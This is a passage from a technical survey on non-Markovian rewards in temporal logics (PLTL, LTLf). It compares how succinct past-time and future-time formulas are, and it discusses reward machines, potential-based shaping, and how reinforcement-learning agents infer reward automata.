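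Gretton proposed \$\*FLTL to express all regular sets. It has several numbered reward symbols. In the example with an even number of steps, $p$ at step 0 earns \$₁, $p$ right after \$₁ earns \$₂, and $p$ right after \$₂ earns \$₁. The designer assigns a reward value only to \$₂ and uses \$₁ for bookkeeping. Progression still takes time linear in the length of the formula.

### Rewards that no finite list can give

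A logic that can define every behaviour a designer cares about can still be too limited in the rewards it assigns. With $m$ pairs of formulas and numbers, the reward at any one step can take at most $2^m$ values, one for each combination of true and false formulas. PLTL can produce a reward function exactly when the function has finitely many values and the histories that earn each value form a star-free set. One pair per value is then enough.

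Suppose a robot should receive a growing bonus for good service, with 1 after one good step in a row, 2 after two, and so on. For each $k$, PLTL can express "at least $k$ good steps in a row", but the designer would need infinitely many such formulas, each worth 1, and a specification can contain only finitely many formula-reward pairs. LDLf has the same limit. The bonus is still a sensible reward, because its discounted total is finite. If it is $i$ at step $i$, the total at $\beta = 0.9$ is $0.9/0.01 = 90$. The designer can cap the bonus at 10 and use ten pairs.

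The total reward can grow over time. A robot that earns 1 for each delivery has an undiscounted return equal to its number of deliveries, although no single reward is greater than 1. The limit matters only if the reward at one step has to grow without bound or vary continuously.

### Graded values and data

Adalat and Belardinelli make rewards vary continuously by giving each proposition a value between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "not" subtracts a value from 1, and "eventually" takes the largest value so far. A taxi can then receive a reward of 30 times its highest closeness to the passenger so far, where closeness ranges from 0 to 1.

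If closeness has only the five values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, four ordinary pairs give the same reward. Each is worth 7.5, and the first is (once *closeness* ≥ 0.25 : 7.5). The same method works for any graded formula in a process with finitely many states, because minimum, maximum and "not" can produce only finitely many values there. In such a process, the graded logic is more convenient but no more expressive. In a process with continuous states, graded formulas can produce rewards that no finite list of pairs can give. But they can't produce the growing bonus, because a formula's value never exceeds 1.

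The tracker must also store numbers, such as the best closeness so far. Adalat and Belardinelli keep these in registers, but their printed definition of the expanded process leaves the registers out of the state. The registers must be added for the reward to depend only on the expanded state.

In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) extend the propositions instead. The designer can replace a bare symbol such as *at_box* with a first-order formula about data, for example that the robot is within a distance $r$ of the box and that the box is labelled H123 and weighs less than 10. A solver checks at each step whether the formula is true, so nobody has to program a separate test for every symbol.

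The full logic can also compare a variable's value at one step with its value at the next. Such comparisons can make it impossible for any program to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, so Olivieri and colleagues leave them out. Each condition on the data then concerns a single step, and replacing it with a proposition gives an ordinary LTLf formula. Designers can describe each step in much more detail, but they get no new temporal patterns and still can't express that an event has happened an even number of times.

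One reward in the Miconic elevator domain depends on whether the elevator is higher than it was one step ago. This is a counterexample to Olivieri and colleagues, who argue that comparisons between steps are neither natural nor useful for rewards. With a fixed number of floors, a designer can express the comparison in PLTL by listing every pair of floors. This is impossible for a drone whose height is a real number, so the designer would have to add the previous height to the state by hand.

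## Are past-time formulas shorter than future-time ones?

Neither past-time nor future-time formulas are shorter in general, although PLTL and LTLf can express the same behaviours. Some rewards have short formulas in PLTL but need exponentially longer ones in LTLf, and for others the reverse is true. Three results in the literature are easy to confuse because each involves an exponential gap between past and future.

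| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| a future-time logic, with and without added past operators | adding past operators never makes the shortest formula longer and sometimes makes it exponentially shorter |
| PLTL and LTLf | each is exponentially shorter for some behaviours |
| the smallest DFA for a formula | at most exponential in the formula's length for PLTL, up to double exponential for LTLf |

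Exponential growth means growth like $2^n$, and double exponential growth means growth like $2^{2^n}$. For $n = 5$ these are 32 and about 4.3 billion.

### Adding past operators to a future-time logic

*Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past* (Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, 2002) gave the first direct proof that past operators can make formulas exponentially shorter. *Temporal logic with past is exponentially more succinct* (Markey, 2003) is a short note on this result. The result compares LTL with a logic that has both past and future operators, over infinite runs. The 2002 paper calls the second logic PLTL, which is easily confused with the pure-past logic of the same name.

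Their example works for any propositions, but a room with $n$ switches and a lamp makes it concrete. The rule is that whenever the switches are set as they were at step 0, the lamp must also be as it was at step 0. Let $s_i$ mean that switch $i$ is on, and let *first* abbreviate ¬ previously *true*, which holds only at step 0. The mixed formula is

$$\text{always}\Big(\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \big(s_i \leftrightarrow \text{once}(\textit{first} \wedge s_i)\big) \rightarrow \big(\textit{lamp} \leftrightarrow \text{once}(\textit{first} \wedge \textit{lamp})\big)\Big),$$

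and its length grows in proportion to $n$.

Now suppose $\varphi$ is an LTL formula for the same rule. Its truth at a step depends only on that step and later ones, so "always $\varphi$" applies the rule from every step as if the run began there. Any two steps with the same switch settings must therefore have the same lamp. An automaton that checks this has to store, for each of the $2^n$ settings, whether the lamp was on or off when that setting came up, which takes at least $2^{2^n}$ states. An LTL formula of length $m$ has an automaton with at most $2^m$ states, ignoring constants in the exponent, so $\varphi$ must have length of order $2^n$.

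An LTL formula is never shorter than the shortest equivalent formula in the mixed logic, because every LTL formula also belongs to the mixed logic. Checking a program against a formula has the same worst-case complexity in both logics. It is PSPACE-complete, which means that it needs memory polynomial in the length of the input.

Laroussinie and colleagues also studied an operator called "now", which discards everything before the present step. With it, a designer can require that after each reset, an alarm rings only if a problem has occurred since that reset. The operator can make formulas exponentially shorter still, but checking them can take exponential memory.

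None of this settles how PLTL compares with LTLf, because a designer who switches from LTLf to PLTL gains past operators but loses future ones.

### Why $m$ operators need at most $m$ bits

The tracker from the 1997 translation stores at most one yes-or-no variable for each temporal operator in a PLTL formula. A formula with $m$ temporal operators therefore needs at most $2^m$ memories. A DFA's state must also record whether the formula is true now, which takes one more bit, so the DFA needs at most $2^{m+1}$ states.

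In their paper on pure-past logics, De Giacomo and colleagues use the rule that a passenger must buy a new ticket before every bus ride:

always so far (*bus* → previously (¬*bus* since *ticket*)).

It has three temporal operators, but two variables are enough. One variable, $t$, stands for "previously (¬*bus* since *ticket*)" and records whether the passenger has an unused ticket. The other, $v$, records whether the passenger has ever ridden without one. Both start false, and the tracker updates them as follows:

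$$t \leftarrow \textit{ticket} \vee (\neg\textit{bus} \wedge t), \qquad v \leftarrow v \vee (\textit{bus} \wedge \neg t).$$

Suppose the passenger buys a ticket at step 0 and rides at steps 1 and 3. At step 1, $t$ is true, so the ride is allowed. That ride uses up the ticket, so $t$ becomes false and the ride at step 3 permanently breaks the rule. Two bits can encode four memory states, but the tracker needs only three, because tickets no longer matter once the passenger has broken the rule.

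This kind of tracker doesn't work for an LTLf formula, because the truth of its subformulas depends on steps that haven't happened yet. Progression leaves a condition on the rest of the trace, such as "either $f$ must hold from here, or both $g$ and $h$ must". With $m$ subformulas there are $2^m$ combinations of truth values, and each condition specifies which of them are acceptable, so there can be up to $2^{2^m}$ different conditions. For three subformulas, a past-time tracker has at most 8 memory states, while a future-time one may have up to 256.

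De Giacomo and colleagues prove the two bounds with alternating automata, which can split into several copies that must all accept. An LTLf formula has an alternating automaton of about its own length. Converting this automaton to a DFA takes two steps, and each can increase the size exponentially. For a past-time formula, they replace every past operator with its future counterpart and build the alternating automaton for the result. A 1981 theorem then gives a DFA that reads the trace in the opposite direction, with a single exponential increase in size. The proof also covers the past-time version of LDLf, so a designer can add regular expressions to a past-time logic and keep the single exponential bound.

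The difference carries over to decision processes. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, solving an NMRDP takes time at most exponential in the length of pure-past reward formulas, but double exponential in the worst case for LTLf or LDLf. The difference in worst-case complexity disappears for planning in deterministic domains, because the planner can use a nondeterministic automaton (NFA), which may have several possible next states and accepts if at least one series of choices ends in an accepting state. The planner searches for a plan and a series of choices together. This doesn't work when outcomes are random, because a choice made in advance may be right for only some of them.

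### A short formula with an enormous memory

In the paper on monitoring rewards, De Giacomo and colleagues describe a behaviour that has a fairly short LTLf formula but no reward machine of reasonable size, so the LTLf bound is not just a weakness of the proof. In their example, a robot performs routines of $n$ moves and marks the end of each with the action *done*. At some point it observes a command, and it then has to repeat any routine it has performed before.

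Take $n = 2$ and the moves *left* and *right*. The history

*done, left, right, done, right, right, done, command, left, right, done*

earns a reward, because *left, right* appears before the command. If the robot answered the command with *right, left*, it would earn nothing.

The LTLf formula has two parts, where *move* means that the robot makes one of its moves:

$$\neg\textit{command} \text{ until } \Big(\textit{command} \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \text{next}^i\, \textit{move} \wedge \text{next}^{n+1}\, \text{always } \textit{done}\Big)$$

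$$\text{eventually } \Big(\textit{done} \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \bigvee_{a} \big(\text{next}^i\, a \wedge \text{always}(\textit{command} \rightarrow \text{next}^i\, a)\big)\Big)$$

The upper part requires a single command, followed by exactly $n$ moves and then only *done*. The lower part picks out an earlier *done* and compares the moves after it with the moves after the command, one position at a time. As printed, it doesn't require the earlier routine to end after $n$ moves. Adding $\text{next}^{n+1}\, \textit{done}$ inside the large brackets fixes this. The formula's length is of order $n^2$, because $\text{next}^i$ stands for $i$ operators and $i$ runs from 1 to $n$.

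With two possible moves there are $2^n$ routines of $n$ moves, and the robot may have performed any set of them before the command. Every reward machine for this behaviour needs a different state for each set. If one history contains *left, right* and another does not, the same continuation, *command, left, right, done*, should earn a reward after only one of them. There are $2^{2^n}$ sets, so the machine needs at least that many states, which is 16 for $n = 2$ and over four billion for $n = 5$.

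The tracker now gives a lower bound on the length of any PLTL formula for the same reward. If the formula has $m$ temporal operators, its tracker has at most $2^m$ memories, and these must be enough for all the sets:

$$2^m \ge 2^{2^n}, \quad \text{so} \quad m \ge 2^n.$$

The table compares this minimum with the repaired LTLf formula for two moves.

| Length of routine | Temporal operators in the LTLf formula | Minimum in any PLTL formula | Minimum number of memories |
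|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 32 | $2^{32}$ |
| 10 | 320 | 1,024 | $2^{1{,}024}$ |
| 20 | 1,135 | 1,048,576 | $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ |

A designer can write a PLTL formula of roughly the minimum length by listing every routine separately. This would be tedious, but it would make the size of the problem obvious before anyone tried to build the machine.

### Running the trace backward

Swapping the past and future operators in a formula, as in the proof that PLTL and LTLf are equally expressive, gives a formula of the same length that is true of exactly the reversed traces. So if a property has a shorter formula in one logic than in the other, the reversed property has a shorter formula in the other logic, by the same amount.

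In the reverse of the last example, the robot performs one routine, then observes the command, and must later perform the same routine again. Swapping the operators in the last example's LTLf formula gives a PLTL formula for this behaviour, also with length of order $n^2$. Any LTLf formula for it needs at least $2^n$ temporal operators, because swapping the operators in one with fewer would give a PLTL formula for the original behaviour with fewer than the minimum. The reversed behaviour also needs much less memory, since only the one routine before the command matters.

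Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*, proved the general result that each logic is exponentially shorter than the other for some behaviours. Their examples compare whole states. Suppose a state consists of $k$ propositions $p_1, \ldots, p_k$, and consider two rewards:

- Return to the start: some step after step 0 had the same state as step 0.
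- Repetition: the present state has occurred before.

With *last* again marking the final step of the history, the short formulas are

$$\text{once}\Big(\text{previously } \textit{true} \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \big(p_i \leftrightarrow \text{once}(\textit{first} \wedge p_i)\big)\Big)$$

in PLTL for a return to the start, and

$$\text{eventually}\Big(\text{next } \textit{true} \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \big(p_i \leftrightarrow \text{eventually}(\textit{last} \wedge p_i)\big)\Big)$$

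in LTLf for repetition. Artale and colleagues leave out "previously *true*" and "next *true*". Without the former, a run that starts with every proposition false counts as having returned immediately.

A PLTL formula can refer to step 0 from anywhere in the history, so it can compare any step with the first one. But after moving back to an earlier step, it has no operator for returning to the present. It therefore can't compare an arbitrary earlier state with the present state one proposition at a time, and needs a separate case for each possible state. An LTLf formula can compare any step with the last one, but not with the first. The short formula for the repetition reward is therefore in LTLf, even though the reward seems suited to past-time logic.

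For the repetition reward, the memory has to record which states have occurred. There are $2^k$ possible states and $2^{2^k}$ sets of them, counting the empty set before the run starts. Any PLTL formula for the reward therefore needs at least $2^k$ temporal operators. A disjunction of $s$ ∧ previously once $s$ over all states $s$ needs exactly $2^k$ tracker variables, so that is the minimum number of variables. By reversal, any LTLf formula for a return to the start also needs at least $2^k$ temporal operators. With ten propositions, that is at least 1,024 operators, compared with 22 in the PLTL formula for the same reward if *first* counts as one.

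Artale and colleagues proved their theorem differently, and one step of their proof is wrong. They consider the behaviour "some two steps have the same state" and claim that every NFA for it needs a double exponential number of states. $2^k + 2$ states are enough, because the NFA can guess which state will recur, store it, and wait for it. The journal version, *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2024), repeats the step. The theorem still holds, because even an NFA needs a double exponential number of states for the opposite behaviour, in which no state recurs, and negating a formula adds only one symbol. The tracker argument proves the theorem without using an NFA.

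### Why translation doesn't help

The LTLf formula in the repeated-routine example takes exponential space to write in PLTL. Writing every reward in LTLf and having a program translate it is therefore not a general way to get PLTL's smaller worst-case automata.

The best known general translation from LTLf to PLTL has a triple-exponential upper bound on formula size. De Giacomo and colleagues build a DFA, which can be double exponential in the size of the LTLf formula, then convert it to a PLTL formula using Maler and Pnueli's 1990 method, which can add a third exponential. The same upper bound holds from PLTL to LTLf. Translating between LDLf and its past-time counterpart, in either direction, causes at most a double-exponential increase in size. In 2024, Artale and colleagues still gave one exponential as the best lower bound and three as the best upper bound for translating LTLf into PLTL.

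The answer is known more precisely for simpler formulas. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *A Singly Exponential Transformation of LTL[X, F] into Pure Past LTL*, translate formulas whose only temporal operators are next and eventually into past-time formulas, with a single exponential increase in length. *Succinctness of Cosafety Fragments of LTL via Combinatorial Proof Systems (extended version)* (2024) proves this is optimal by giving future-time formulas of length proportional to $n$ whose past-time equivalents have length exponential in $n$, in fragments without two-place operators such as until.

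Problems in PLTL can take less time to solve even when the PLTL formula is shorter, as the return-to-start behaviour shows. Artale and colleagues consider the problem of deciding whether an agent can make a formula true whatever its environment does. For return-to-start, the standard method takes exponential time with the PLTL formula. With an LTLf formula it can take triple exponential time, because the method is double exponential and the formula is already exponentially long. For repetition, the worst case is double exponential in both logics. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) extends the comparison to infinite runs, using a logic based on past-time formulas and a standard future-time logic. The two can express the same properties, and each is sometimes exponentially shorter, but finding a strategy takes exponentially less time in the worst case with the past-time logic.

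### Choosing a direction for a reward

These gaps rarely matter for everyday rewards. For example, "the robot is in the kitchen and has passed through the hall" is *kitchen* ∧ once *hall* in PLTL and eventually (*hall* ∧ eventually (*kitchen* ∧ *last*)) in LTLf. The twelve patterns that Brafman and colleagues rewrote in LDLf are also short in both past-time and future-time logic, except that a time limit of $k$ steps takes more symbols as $k$ grows. Brafman and colleagues add that the DFA for an LDLf formula is usually manageable in practice, although it can be double exponential in size.

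Translating by hand is still risky. De Giacomo and colleagues give an LTLf version of the bus rule that is only slightly longer than the PLTL one, but the printed formula is missing a negation. As printed, it requires a bus ride at step 0, before the passenger could have bought a ticket, so no history satisfies both the LTLf and PLTL versions.

The table lists rewards for which the choice between past-time and future-time formulas does or doesn't matter. The entries for formulas give the number of temporal operators, which is approximate unless it is a minimum. "Memories" are what the tracker must be able to store between steps if any state can follow any other.

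| Reward | PLTL | LTLf | Memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ now, and $g$ at some time so far | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $f$ was true exactly $n$ steps ago | $n$ | about $n$ | $2^n$ |
| the present state is the same as the first | about $2k$ | about $2k$ | $2^k + 1$ |
| some later state was the same as the first | about $2k$ | at least $2^k$ | $2^k + 2$ |
| the present state has occurred before | at least $2^k$ | about $2k$ | $2^{2^k}$ |
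| the robot repeats an earlier routine of $n$ moves | at least $2^n$ | order $n^2$ | at least $2^{2^n}$ |

A designer can estimate the worst case for a PLTL formula by counting its temporal operators, including those hidden in abbreviations. A formula with twenty operators never needs more than about a million memories. The corresponding limit for an LTLf formula is too large to be useful, so the designer has to build the automaton to find out its size.

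The largest memories come from rewards that depend on a set of past events, when each event could be any of exponentially many things. Suppose a designer encourages a robot to explore by rewarding every state it hasn't visited before. The LTLf formula is just the negation of the one for repetition, but with ten propositions there are 1,024 possible states and $2^{1{,}024}$ possible sets of visited states. If only ten particular rooms matter, the designer can use ten pairs of the form (*room* ∧ ¬ previously once *room* : 1). The tracker then needs ten bits, or 1,024 memories. This saves memory because the reward depends on less information, and the same change would save as much in LTLf.

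A small memory doesn't guarantee a short PLTL formula, though. Suppose a robot starts $n$ jobs at the same moment, and each condition $p_i$ must stay true until its own event $q_i$ happens. In LTLf, the reward for having done this at some time is

$$\text{eventually}\big((p_1 \text{ until } q_1) \wedge \ldots \wedge (p_n \text{ until } q_n)\big).$$

A DFA needs at most $2^n$ states for this, because it only has to track the earliest starting point that hasn't failed. Any job finished for a later starting point is also finished for that one. But the past-time formula that Artale and colleagues give lists all $n!$ orders in which the events can happen. In 2023 they conjectured, for the version over infinite runs, that no past-time formula can be shorter than $n!$. For ten jobs, the reward would then need a formula with more than 3.6 million symbols, compared with at most 1,024 states for a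 DFA.

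## How does a learning agent use these rewards?

A planner knows the probability of every transition and the full list of reward formulas before it acts. In reinforcement learning, the agent knows only which states and actions exist, and it has to improve its policy from the states and rewards it experiences. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted total the agent can earn by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. When the agent receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the algorithm moves the estimate toward what just happened:

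$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. The update assumes that $r$ depends only on $s$ and $a$, so it isn't suitable for an NMRDP.

The tracker solves this problem for learners as it does for planners. It runs beside the environment and computes the reward, and the learner treats the environment's state and the tracker's memory as a single state. De Giacomo and colleagues prove, for LTLf and LDLf, that learning in an NMRDP with hidden transition probabilities and reward formulas reduces to learning in the expanded process, where the transitions and rewards are hidden too. They add that the result holds for past-time formulas.

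An agent that acts in the original environment with a tracker attached is already sampling from the expanded process, so nobody has to construct that process. The agent doesn't need to know the formulas either, because it learns how its actions affect the tracker by trying them, just as it learns their other effects.

The price is a larger table, since each bit of the tracker's memory can double the number of values to learn.

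### What the learner has to see

The reduction requires the learner to observe the tracker's memory. Suppose a robot at a coffee machine can only *grind* or *brew*, and it receives a reward of 1 for brewing immediately after grinding, written *brew* ∧ previously *grind*. The environment has a single state, so a learner without memory estimates one value for each action, and grinding is never rewarded directly. If the robot mostly brews but picks a random action 10% of the time, 5% of its brews follow a grind, so with $\beta = 0.9$ Q-learning converges to a value of 0.5 for brewing and 0.45 for grinding. Once the robot stops exploring, it always brews because brewing has the higher value, and it earns nothing.

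With the tracker's one bit, "previously *grind*", the learner has four values:

| Previous action was *grind*? | Value of *grind* | Value of *brew* |
|---|---|---|
| no | **4.74** | 4.26 |
| yes | 4.74 | **5.26** |

The robot now alternates between the two actions, for a discounted total reward of 4.74. Without the bit, its best policy is to choose between them by tossing a coin at every step, which is worth 2.25.

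Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe the same failure on a slot-machine problem with several arms, where one reward requires playing arm 3 twice and then arm 2. Ordinary learners settle on a single arm and earn 0. Gaon and Brafman also point out that a memoryless coffee robot may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much effort making it takes.

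The tracker also has to detect the propositions reliably, because a detection error can stay in its state and affect later rewards, whereas a mistake in an ordinary reward function affects only one step. If a detector for *request* gives a false alarm on 1% of steps, the probability that "once *request*" has wrongly become true within 100 steps is 63%. The robot is then rewarded for bringing coffee that nobody requested, and learns to do so. In most systems a programmer writes the detectors by hand, which Olivieri and colleagues consider error-prone.

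### Rewards that rarely come

Even with a perfect tracker, a learner gets no reward until it has satisfied the whole formula. Another of Gaon and Brafman's slot-machine rewards requires pulling arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. If there are four arms, a random player makes those five choices in order with probability 1/1,024. The sequence can end at 16 places in a 20-step episode, so the player earns the reward about once in 64 episodes. Each extra step in the sequence makes the reward roughly four times rarer.

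Reward shaping gives the learner something to go on in the meantime. Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, assign a number $\Phi(q)$, called a potential, to each state $q$ of the formula's DFA. When the DFA moves from $q$ to $q'$, the agent receives an extra reward of

$$F = \beta\,\Phi(q') - \Phi(q).$$

Their example is a care robot that earns 100 if its patient takes medication after lunch. The DFA has a state for "no lunch yet", one for "lunch but no medication" and one for "both, in the right order", with potentials of 0, 50 and 100. With $\beta = 0.9$, the extra rewards are:

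| From | To | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| no lunch yet | no lunch yet | 0 |
| no lunch yet | lunch | 45 |
| lunch | lunch | −5 |
| lunch | both | 40 |
| both | both | −10 |

The robot gets a signal as soon as the patient has lunch, and a small penalty for each step of delay after that. If the patient takes the medication before lunch, the run can no longer satisfy the formula, and the designer can give that situation a potential of 0.

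Shaping can't change which policy is best, because the extra rewards cancel. Over the first $n$ steps they add up to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \beta^i \big(\beta\,\Phi(q_{i+1}) - \Phi(q_i)\big) = \beta^n \Phi(q_n) - \Phi(q_0).$$

In an endless run, $\beta^n \Phi(q_n)$ shrinks to zero, so every policy's value changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(q_0)$, which is 0 here. For example, if the patient has lunch on the first move and medication on the second, the extra rewards are 45, then 40, then −10 on every later move, and their discounted total is $45 + 36 - 81 = 0$. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general result in 1999, and it also covers near-optimal policies.

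If the episode ends after $n$ steps, the leftover term $\beta^n \Phi(q_n)$ depends on what the agent did. Without discounting, a robot that serves lunch but forgets the medication would keep a reward of 50 for completing half the task. Camacho and colleagues therefore add a compulsory last action that subtracts the remaining potential.

The designer can choose the potentials in many ways. One is to base them on the DFA's distance from an accepting state. Another, suggested by Camacho and colleagues, is to give the same positive potential to every state from which success is still possible. They tested shaping only on planners, but the cancellation argument applies equally to learners that receive the DFA's state as input.

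The potentials depend only on the DFA, which limits how much they help. In the medication example, the robot gets no guidance on where to find the pills, even if it has to search many rooms. Adalat and Belardinelli raise this objection to automatic shaping, and it is one reason they prefer graded propositions.

### Reward machines

A designer can also skip the formula and draw the finite-state machine directly. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed this in 2018 under the name reward machines. The learner uses a reward machine just as it uses a tracker. As Olivieri and colleagues note, the DFA of an LTLf formula is a reward machine with only two possible rewards, and the same is true of a PLTL formula's DFA.

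Some finite-state machines have no equivalent PLTL formula, because PLTL can't track whether a count is odd or even. For example, no PLTL formula can reward every second delivery, though a two-state machine can. A machine also shows how much memory the reward needs, which is hard to see from a formula. But the designer has to specify every state of the machine, and a formula with ten temporal operators can correspond to a machine with a thousand states.

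Research on reward machines also produced a way to learn faster, called counterfactual experiences. The learner knows the machine's rules, so after each real step it can work out what would have happened if the machine had been in any other state. Suppose the coffee robot brews without having ground any beans and earns nothing. From this step it can also learn that brewing after grinding would have earned 1, even if it has never earned a reward.

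This largely solves the problem of the robot that has to learn twice how a door works, because one real experience with the door now covers every machine state. However, the learner must have the machine itself, whereas the reduction theorem only requires it to see the machine's current state. With a PLTL tracker of $m$ bits, each real step can produce up to $2^m$ experiences, so for long formulas the learner would have to use only a sample of them.

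### When nobody gives the learner a tracker

The methods above require someone to supply a formula or a machine. Gaon and Brafman's agent instead stores its past traces, marks which ones ended in a reward, and infers a DFA from them. It adds the DFA's state to its own state and continues learning, revising the DFA when new traces contradict it.

They tried two algorithms for inferring the DFA, L\* and EDSM. L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, requires a teacher who can answer whether a given trace earns the reward and whether a proposed DFA is correct. Here the agent has to act as the teacher, so it answers queries about traces by trying to reproduce them and accepts a proposed DFA until some trace contradicts it. EDSM needs no teacher. It arranges the stored traces in a tree and merges states that the data don't distinguish.

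Gaon and Brafman prove that the L\* version converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if a DFA can describe the reward, the underlying learner converges on ordinary MDPs, and the agent keeps trying every action. The proof doesn't fully apply to the program they tested, because that program records a trace as unrewarded after a fixed number of failed attempts to reproduce it, and this record may be wrong.

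The experiments combined each method with Q-learning and with R-max, an algorithm that assumes unexplored actions are as good as possible. On the slot machines, learners that received the correct DFA found the best policy within 100,000 steps. When learners had to infer the DFA, those using L\* did much better than those using EDSM, because an agent that controls every event can easily reproduce any trace.

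In the other test, a robot cleans stains and collects fruit on a 5×5 grid. It moves in the intended direction 60% of the time, and its other actions fail 40% of the time. Each experiment ran for 25 million steps.

| Reward | L\* | EDSM |
|---|---|---|
| the first fruit picked after cleaning all stains, paid three steps late | poor | optimal with Q-learning after about 3 million steps |
| a fruit picked right after two moves to the right | optimal | stuck on a worse policy |
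| two different history-based rewards at once | only part of the rewards | only part of the rewards |

L\* struggled where it needed long traces, since the robot could rarely repeat one exactly. EDSM worked only when Gaon and Brafman gradually shortened the traces, kept at most 1,000 unrewarded ones, and rejected any DFA with more than 20 states. In some cases plain R-max, with no memory at all, beat the more sophisticated methods. On a grid, the robot's position often shows how far it has got in the task, so a fixed route can earn the reward without a tracker. Gaon and Brafman expect this to happen less often in larger environments.

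### Inferring the reward when the world is known

*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) studies an easier problem, in which the agent knows the transition probabilities and only the reward is hidden. The agent uses L\* to infer a reward machine. In the main example, it finds a treasure map, buys equipment or hires a guide, collects the treasure and sells it to a jeweller, and the rewards depend on the order of these steps. The agent inferred the correct machine in every trial, even when a quarter of its actions failed. Using this machine, it earned an average return of 495 to 1,459, depending on how often actions failed, compared with about −1,800 for random actions.

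*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) is a later version that makes better use of the known probabilities. To answer a query such as "what are the rewards for map, guide, treasure, jeweller?", the agent computes the strategy that produces this sequence in the fewest expected steps, counting restarts. An expert also supplies a value that the agent should be able to reach. If the best policy under the current machine falls short of that value, the machine must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it receives rewards that contradict the machine. Otherwise it follows the policy until it finds such a contradiction.

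Rens and colleagues prove that the agent eventually reaches the expert's value if that value is achievable, but it may never do better. In the treasure example, the expert's value was 9 and the best possible average reward is 9.884 per step, so an agent with a slightly wrong machine could stay at 9 if it never encountered a contradiction.

| Problem | Best average reward | Expert's value | Queries about traces |
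|---|---|---|---|
| treasure map | 9.884 | 9 | 835 |
| office robot delivering mail and doughnuts | 0.383 | 0.3 | 6,060 |
| grid with two kinds of marked cell | 0.1624 | 0.15 | 850 |

The method clearly outperformed a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network in place of Q-learning's table. But the comparison was uneven, because the network had to learn the transitions that the other agent already knew. The network's input also included how often each past event had occurred but not in what order, so it lacked information needed to predict rewards that depend on order. Rens and colleagues say they wanted a reasonable baseline rather than an excellent one.

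In the office problem, L\* also found a smaller machine than the one the problem's designers had drawn, by merging two pairs of states. But L\* produces a machine rather than a formula, and a person may find the machine hard to read. Gaon and Brafman suggest searching directly for a short LTLf formula, which may take less data when such a formula can express the true reward.

### Graded rewards in twelve environments

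Adalat and Belardinelli tried to make temporal rewards less sparse with graded monitors, in a paper published at the AAAI conference in 2026. In twelve standard environments, they compared the environment's own reward function with a true-or-false monitor and a graded monitor. They used Q-learning for the six grid worlds and PPO, which adjusts a neural-network policy in small steps, for the six control problems. The table gives average task completion in percent over all of training, so it reflects both how fast the agent learned and how well it performed by the end.

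| Environment | Own reward | True-or-false | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | **99.1** | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Cartpole | **44.7** | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | **42.3** |
| Pendulum | **74.4** | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Bipedal Walker | **16.8** | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | **57.5** | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | **62.2** | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | **85.3** | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | **71.2** | 46.5 | 52.8 |
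| Island Navigation | **96.8** | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt | **61.0** | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | **53.2** |

The graded monitor beat the true-or-false one in every environment except Frozen Lake, although the paper says the graded monitor consistently matched or outperformed the other. The gain was 90 points in Acrobot and 27 in Pendulum, but at most 7 elsewhere. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that in grid worlds, distance to the goal is a poor measure of progress because it ignores obstacles.

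The environment's own reward still did best in nine of the twelve. It did best in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, even though the measure of task completion there favoured the monitors. That measure is the average of "balanced" and "close to the goal position", the same two graded quantities for which the graded monitor gives reward.

Most of these tasks depend very little on history. Balancing a pole or swinging up a pendulum is an ordinary Markovian problem, so the experiments show more about the value of frequent rewards than about learning from temporal rewards.

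### First-order formulas and hindsight

Olivieri and colleagues tested tasks where order matters. In one, a car in a parking area has to reach point A and then point B without entering an unsafe zone. In PLTL this would be once ($B$ ∧ once $A$) ∧ always so far *safe*. The car's position is continuous and the reward comes only at the end, so random driving rarely earns it.

Their remedy combines counterfactual experiences with hindsight experience replay, a method for learning from failed attempts by changing the goal afterwards. If the car was supposed to reach B but stopped somewhere else, the learner stores the attempt again as a successful attempt to reach the place where it stopped. A neural network can then generalise from places the car has reached to places it hasn't. To use this with a temporal formula, Olivieri and colleagues define a goal as a state of the expanded process, so each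 goal includes both the car's position and the DFA's state. For a DFA with $|Q|$ states, the combined method adds $2|Q|$ artificial trajectories for every real one.

They trained the car on four tasks of increasing difficulty, with 20 runs for each method, using DDPG, a learning algorithm for continuous actions.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DDPG alone | struggled on most tasks and failed completely on the harder ones |
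| with counterfactual experiences | coped better with larger DFAs, but helped little when the goal was hard to find |
| with hindsight replay | helped when the goal was hard to find, with mixed results otherwise |
| with both | best or close to best on every task, and the only method to solve the hardest |

Counterfactual experiences help the agent learn what each stage of the formula requires, and hindsight replay helps it learn how to reach different places.

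### How common are past-time formulas in learning?

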